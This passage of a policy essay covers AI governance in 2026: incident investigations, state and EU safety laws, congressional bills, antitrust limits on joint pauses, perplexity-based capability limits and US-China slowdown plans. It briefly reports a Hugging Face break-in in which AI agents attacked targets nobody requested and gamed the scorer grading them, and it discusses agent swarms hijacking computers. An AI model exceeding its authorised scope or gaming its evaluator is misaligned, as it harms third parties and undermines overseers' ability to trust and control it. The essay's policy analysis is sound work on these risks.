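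OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it limited the public report to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, though the private report had more than 100. METR could tell readers if a redaction affected its conclusions, and said that none did except where noted. OpenAI published its own account the same day, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found important matters that the company still hadn't disclosed.

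A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted a law requiring companies, after sufficiently severe incidents, to give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. METR had already called for companies to log incidents and open the worst to outside investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Compulsory access would also relieve investigators of the worry METR described, because a company couldn't deny them the next case over a harsh report.

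### Laws already passed

By August 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. The table compares the two best known, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with the European Union's AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report on new models | Much the same, under a new state oversight office | Test the most capable models, reduce their "systemic" risks and secure them |
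| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Power to block a model | None | None | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
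| Dates | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

Developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, so a company can use a competitor clause in its framework without breaking the law. The company must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to use any. California also receives summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

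The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, much like California's vetoed SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. Stop conditions can weaken in a legislature as well as in a company, although the public can see how legislators voted.

The state penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The maximum European fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or eleven days' worth, which would be large enough to matter to executives.

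European law also comes closest to a general stop condition. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable and, with some exceptions, to use independent evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

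The EU AI Act's incident rules also have a gap, because lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident with AI systems in mind, rather than the models inside them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues for interpreting the definition by its purpose, because a purely literal reading could defeat the point of reporting.

### Proposals in Congress

Three major proposals for American law had appeared by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in what a developer would have to do before the government stepped in.

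- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a dangerous model, but developers would have little notice of what counts as dangerous.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The developer would have to wait for a yes, whereas under an ordinary blocking power it can go ahead until someone says no.
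- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all four requirements for an outside check. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the company for access or money, and the regulator could act on their findings. Its main weakness is that most of its measures wouldn't start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, those measures would begin in autumn 2028, two years after Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research.

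It also resembles what Amodei asked for in November. His outline for legislation includes compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and two principles about the pace of development. Under such a law, Anthropic could no longer dismiss its evaluators, and its rivals would have to admit evaluators too.

Much can depend on a law's definitions. An earlier draft from June, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), proposed licensed private auditors who would check developers' compliance and judge whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with $1 trillion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss would be $500 billion. The draft also defined deployment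 as making a model available to third parties, so a rule tied to deployment would not cover models that a company used only internally.

Deadlines can weaken a law as well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed federal framework in which the government's testing centre must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer can go ahead. Suppose five companies each release six major models a year and the centre has one team that needs four weeks per model. The team could evaluate 13 of the 30 models, and the other 17 could be released without a finished evaluation. A safer rule would make the developer wait for the evaluation to finish, though the government would then need enough staff to avoid long delays.

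None of the three proposals is law, and any formal bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the Democrats' control of both houses to make legislation more likely, even if the White House is unenthusiastic.

### Why a common duty makes competitor clauses unnecessary

Companies justify competitor clauses by pointing to a careless rival. A law that applies the same test to every company removes this problem, because the rival can't release a dangerous model either. If a rival's safer model passes, a company that has to hold its own back will still lose customers, but that gives it a good reason to improve its safeguards.

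For this to work, breaking the law has to cost more than it gains. If a company would gain G by releasing a model illegally, and the chance that it has to pay a fine of F is q, the fine deters it only when

q × F > G.

Suppose an early release is worth $2 billion and the company has an even chance of escaping punishment. A fine would then have to exceed $4 billion to deter the release. California's $1 million fine is far too small, and even the European maximum, about $2 billion at Anthropic's current revenue, would be only half of what is needed. A power to block a model works better because it removes the gain, but it has to cover internal use as well as releases.

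The law also must not restore the exception. If each company sets its own conditions for stopping in its framework, as under SB 53, the companies share only a nominal duty. Lawmakers could let a regulator suspend a requirement in an emergency, but companies shouldn't be able to exempt themselves by citing what their competitors do.

### Who writes the rules, who pays and who leaves

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that suit them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law, according to ARI. Terry (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei has again asked the government to impose his own proposed regulations on every frontier company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

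As with Yandle's bootleggers, the suspicion is a reason to check a rule's details, not to reject it. A power to block would fall most heavily on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. I worry more about who controls evaluation. If large developers write the standards, choose the evaluators and pay them, newcomers may have to satisfy evaluators who depend on the newcomers' competitors for business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies to cover.

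Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. A compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 20% of revenue at a company with $50 million in sales, 2% at one with $500 million, and about 0.015% at Anthropic's present rate. SB 53 therefore reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That protects start-ups, but it could exempt a well-funded laboratory that has no product yet and is training a very dangerous model. The EU relies mainly on the computing power used in training, which is a better guide to danger than sales. Lawmakers could base safety duties on capability or computing power and fund small developers' evaluations with a levy on large ones.

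Another objection, that strict rules will drive development abroad, is weak against a law that applies based on where a company sells its models. The European act covers American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe, so they can't avoid it by moving training elsewhere unless they also give up European customers. An American frontier developer would also find it hard to move because of the chips and data centres it would need.

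The objection is stronger for developers that already work abroad and don't need American customers. An American law can't stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, and once the company publishes the weights, regulators can do little to stop people from downloading them. China is about three months behind, so even under such a law, American companies would still have one careless rival to point to.

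## Agreements to slow down together

A company acting alone can bind only itself, and a national law can't bind a developer in another country. Either way, a careless rival remains, which gives others the usual excuse for going ahead. Under a joint limit, every developer capable of building a dangerous model accepts the same stop condition at the same time. Each still gives up revenue while it waits, but it no longer loses customers or its position to a rival that didn't wait. This is why, in Gan's model, a common limit reduced the risk of catastrophe far more than one lab's restraint did.

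### What a joint limit needs

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company thought all the leading developers would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine and thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to keep going at full speed.

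Whatever Anthropic's motives, its two requirements are sensible. The parties also need a measure that tells them when the limit applies, and a response that makes cheating unprofitable. How quickly they must detect cheating depends on how much a cheater could gain in the meantime. Suppose everyone agrees to develop AI at a fraction p of normal speed, and one party secretly works at full speed for t months before the others notice. Its head start, in months of normal progress, is

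t × (1 − p).

If an agreement limits companies to half speed and detecting a violation takes four months, a cheater gains two months on its rivals. That could decide which American company leads, since the leading companies are at most about two months apart. If detection takes one month, the cheater gains only two weeks, which its rivals might tolerate. Under a complete stop, a cheater that goes undetected for four months gains all four, so stricter limits need faster detection.

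To deter cheating, the response has to hurt the cheater more than the head start helps it. A government can fine a company or block its model with little harm to the companies that obeyed. Countries have no government above them, and their main threat is to leave the agreement and race again. That also harms the country that carries it out, so a cheating state may doubt that the others will do it.

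### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatures by its website's count. They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research.

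The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, without saying when anyone should use it. This made the letter easier to sign, and the signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, calling for coordination to slow the race because "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

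Many readers wondered how pacing differed from a pause. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes an answer from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety. Eth compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can switch the engine off. Another reader liked the idea but didn't know how to measure the speed limit.

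Amodei published his three-step plan two months later. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI's growing ability to build its successors had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

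Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. His position isn't surprising, since a slowdown might leave Nvidia with unsold chips, but Parekh shares it. Agreeing on a method has been harder than agreeing on the aim. In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information predicted in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one.

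In November Amodei turned the second step of his plan, coordination within democracies, into two principles for legislation. One would let the government block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. The other would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Amodei points out that companies have long used AI for mundane parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data, but that a model that builds its successor with no human involvement would be dangerous. To separate the two, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that period, a developer could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones.

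### The antitrust problem

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". Under American competition law, agreements between rivals are suspect, usually for good reason. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains how that law might apply to a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these, such as price fixing, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

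Several developers could agree that if any of their models fails a safety test, they will tell one another and all stop developing models of that kind until the risk is under control. Felstead thinks this could be the most practical and useful safety measure available. But a court could easily see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output, a textbook antitrust violation. Even the clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting a rival might be illegal in practice, because OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing but would need an agreement with the other project to assist it.

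Companies may avoid cooperating even where a court would probably side with them, because lawsuits are expensive and their outcomes are uncertain. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only those already on the market. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this limit.

He proposes several remedies, and they would not all help with a pause:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research from automatic condemnation and from triple damages. The act now excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow restrictions tied to a demonstrated risk, provided the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.
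- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. Companies could then warn each other about a failed safety test, but this alone wouldn't let them agree to stop.
- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reissue the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, with explicit protection for safety research.
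- Companies could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A favourable reply would be reassuring, though it wouldn't prevent a private lawsuit.

The amendment is the most direct way to permit a voluntary pause. Companies would need it less if Congress imposed a limit, because a company that obeys a law isn't making a deal with its competitors. They could also each adopt the same limit independently, but if each said it would keep the limit only while the others did, a court might still treat this as an agreement.

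### A limit set by perplexity

On 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. It is measured after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code.

The model reads the code one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gives the correct token the probability pᵢ at each of N steps, then

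loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short line of code probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is 2.83, which means its average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

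The losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from the formula.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
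| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

An improvement from 37% to 47% compounds because it applies to every token. Over 100 tokens, the difference in loss of 0.23 adds up to 23, so the better model gives the passage a probability e²³, or about ten billion, times as high. This helps explain how a small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do.

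Pachocki suggests that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman backed the general idea on 30 November, proposing agreed limits with safeguards required before each step up. OpenAI gave up some secrecy for this, since Pachocki admits the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position.

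Perplexity has advantages as the basis for a stop condition. People can recognise when "a loss below 0.70" has happened, unlike "safety is unsolvable". Loss also follows scaling laws, so a developer can estimate before an expensive training run whether the result would cross the limit. A limit on computing power alone would not account for developers learning to use that power more efficiently. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who thought perplexity much better than computing power for this reason, though he wasn't sure it was exactly the right measure.

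But the condition is incomplete until someone defines the safety milestone that allows developers to continue. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), neither of OpenAI's essays proposes an outside verifier, so each developer would assess itself.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

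The main problem with a loss limit is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index used by Anthropic. A loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would therefore also allow o1. Pachocki himself notes that a model's step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower its perplexity.

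This omission could also change how companies train their models. If the limit keeps them from improving pretraining, they will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". A model that learns to maximise rewards can learn to get them by cheating, as the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did when they targeted the scorer grading their work.

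Developers also measure loss on their own private code, and their figures aren't comparable because some code is more repetitive and easier to predict. A shared test would also need a common unit, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one developer's system splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its average loss per token is 1.00. If the other's splits it into 1,250, its average is 0.80. Under a limit of 0.90, only one of the two models would comply. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

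An outside evaluator could keep a secret test file, test every company's models on it and report their loss per character. Companies would then find it much harder to pick a flattering test, and the evaluator would serve as the verifier missing from OpenAI's essays. This test wouldn't cover reinforcement learning, so the evaluator would need to test finished models as well.

Other measures directly track self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of AI research that AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. A speed limit should catch a rise that fast, but the estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Outsiders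 would struggle to produce a better one. When METR studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, its evaluators and the company's researchers were both very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even though both could see it. Companies in a joint agreement would also face the problem that led Anthropic to redact much of that evidence, since data that proves a company is keeping to the limit may also show its rivals how to catch up.

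### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic took two steps without waiting for these discussions to produce an agreement. It moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance capabilities to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, reports that Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if Anthropic itself judges progress by January unsatisfactory.

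The other step is a small version of the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how much time these steps would gain. All of the estimates have wide uncertainty.

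| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

Anthropic's delay postpones one model by six weeks but slows the research that leads to later models by only an estimated two or three days. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

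A waiting period loses much of its effect for a similar reason. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) points out that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the old model makes research eight times as fast as people alone and the new one would make it ten times as fast, a 60-day wait sets research back by only a fifth of that period, or 12 days. The paper finds that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total and 14-day waits by 37 days. These results agree with Lifland's, but both come from the same underlying model, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the results are roughly right, Amodei's proposed waiting period would gain about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that he said could greatly reduce the risk.

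The estimates cover only how long the steps would delay AI, but Anthropic's main gain may come from moving employees to safety work. A hundred employees working on safety for six weeks would add about 12 person-years of work, and more if they stay. Anthropic would give up only a small part of its lead, which is also why the delay does little to slow AI. A step that delayed AI by a full year would require a single company to give up much more, so it would need the others to join.

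OpenAI has made a similar claim. Altman and Brockman wrote that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief. So two companies have slowed down briefly without a formal agreement, which suggests that a little restraint is possible even in a close race.

### Plan A

Even a firm agreement among American companies would leave out China. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, a slowdown that would bind both the American and Chinese governments. In the scenario, which is not meant as a prediction, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

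The slowdown depends on verifying the large data centres that frontier training needs. Under the agreement, computing power keeps growing, but the governments hold back improvements in algorithms. Although more computing power also makes AI more capable, inspectors can count chips, and governments can switch them off if something goes wrong. A better algorithm is harder to control because it can't be withdrawn once it is known.

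Several developers continue to work under the agreement, unlike in Plan B, where the president merges them into one project. Having several developers makes it less likely that one executive or president will control the only superintelligence. Developers must also publish their research ideas. If they kept advances secret, each government would have a reason to fear that the other was ahead, and outsiders couldn't check a developer's argument that its system was safe.

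Openness was the most disputed part of the plan when the AI Futures Project discussed it with readers on LessWrong. One commenter feared that researchers would discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspections of large data centres useless. He wanted strict limits on sharing new knowledge, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter objected that if both governments learned of such an algorithm and the public didn't, each could run many superintelligent systems without the other knowing.

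A rough calculation shows why the speed of algorithmic progress matters so much here. Suppose inspectors can find any site with more than 10,000 chips, and a dangerous system needs a million. A secret project then falls short by a factor of 100. If better algorithms cut the number of chips needed to a third each year, the safety margin disappears in about four years. If they reduce it by a third each year, the margin lasts about eleven. These numbers are invented, but the relationship holds generally: the time until hidden sites become dangerous is

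ln(M ÷ H) ÷ ln k,

where M is the number of chips a dangerous system needs now, H is the largest number a state can hide, and k is the yearly improvement in efficiency.

Plan A replied that it does slow algorithmic progress considerably, and another reader estimated that about 90% of such progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, controls on data centres would slow algorithmic progress as well as large-scale computing. Growth in the world's stock of chips may be a bigger weakness, because it could also make H larger. One commenter therefore preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and he thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Large projects would be harder to hide, but any algorithmic progress that still occurred could not be undone.

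Another reader interpreted the paper as predicting that the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume. On that view, the two governments should judge the plan by how much alignment research they get done before the collapse, which makes a temporary agreement more worthwhile than it sounds.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, he wants the United States to resume as slowly as it can without losing. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly in his November essay, which Lifland reads as a belief that a domestic slowdown could be enough. Pausing before negotiating is risky, because with a three-month lead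 and one month kept in reserve, the United States could pause completely for only two months unless China also slowed. That is very little time to negotiate a treaty, so it would be better to prepare the inspections and terms before the pause begins. The employees' letter asks the US government to support this preparation.

### A hotline and a compact

Governments have actually done much less. In September 2026, at the time of a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote, along with American encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could stop either side from mistaking an accident for an attack, for example if AI agents escaped from an American test and broke into Chinese computers. It could also help slightly with detection, since an incident reveals something about what a country's developers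 are building. But each government decides what to report, and neither has agreed to a limit.

Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a useful forum for this because it includes both the United States and China.

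A later agreement could use disclosure and independent checks to detect cheating. Burnham has not yet proposed a measure of AI capability, a point at which development must stop, or a penalty. Compacts of principle are easier to sign because they lack such terms, and some governments may sign this one without expecting to change anything. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September. If the talks go slowly, waiting for other countries could become Britain's version of a competitor clause.

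### Who should set the pace

Karpf objects to letting the industry decide how fast it should go. He sees Amodei's September plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic and can be revised by the company when they become inconvenient. He thinks even evaluators inside the company might not remain independent, because if they earn far less than the people at the next desk, they will eventually apply for the same jobs. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop.

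Karpf's warning applies well to any voluntary limit that companies define and measure themselves, including OpenAI's perplexity proposal as it stands. It applies less well to Amodei's November proposals, which came after his article and would let government decide. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Developers still have to help design a limit, because few other people know how training works, but they don't have to set it themselves.

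Sacks's charge of regulatory capture also applies to joint limits, because leading companies that agree on one can look like a cartel, in which competitors agree to produce less and keep out newcomers. Whether the agreement works like a cartel depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If everyone must stop at the same capability, the followers reach that level three months later and the lead disappears. If everyone must work at half speed, the leader stays just as far ahead in capability, and its rivals need six months to reach the leader's current level. Sacks's suspicion therefore applies more strongly to Amodei's waiting period, which is a speed limit and so protects the leader, than to OpenAI's capability limits, which hurt the leader most.

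Customers would wait longer for better products under either version. Felstead's conditions for an antitrust exemption would help keep a safety agreement from becoming an ordinary cartel. If companies must tie a restriction to a specific danger, publish it and let it expire, they can't easily use it to keep prices high for years. Lawmakers would also need to prevent the companies from agreeing on anything else, such as prices.

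### Pacing or a ban

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought that Amodei was offering to slow to 50, and that the only safe choice was to stop. After seeing the 14-day waiting period, he changed the figure to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days of delay, and less in practice because research continues during each wait.

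The metaphor is persuasive if nobody can tell where the edge is. Amodei answers that developers can see better as they go, because researchers learn a great deal from present models about how AI goes wrong. He believes people can build AI safely if they make the right choices. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. The disagreement is largely about what alignment requires. A year or two of slower progress could be enough if alignment mostly takes careful engineering, but would only postpone disaster if it takes scientific discoveries that nobody knows how to make.

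*AI 2040* includes a stricter alternative called Plan S, whose supporters on LessWrong would try to gain more than 25 years. One of the scenario's authors called Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A. A ban is in one respect easier to check than a slowdown, because any large training run breaks it, whereas under a slowdown inspectors have to work out whether a run is bigger or better than allowed. But a ban requires governments to give up more, gives a successful cheater a larger advantage, and has to hold for decades while chips and algorithms may keep improving. Supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing would both need inspectors, counts of chips and a way to test models without revealing their secrets, so they could work together on those tools now, before agreeing on how much to slow down.
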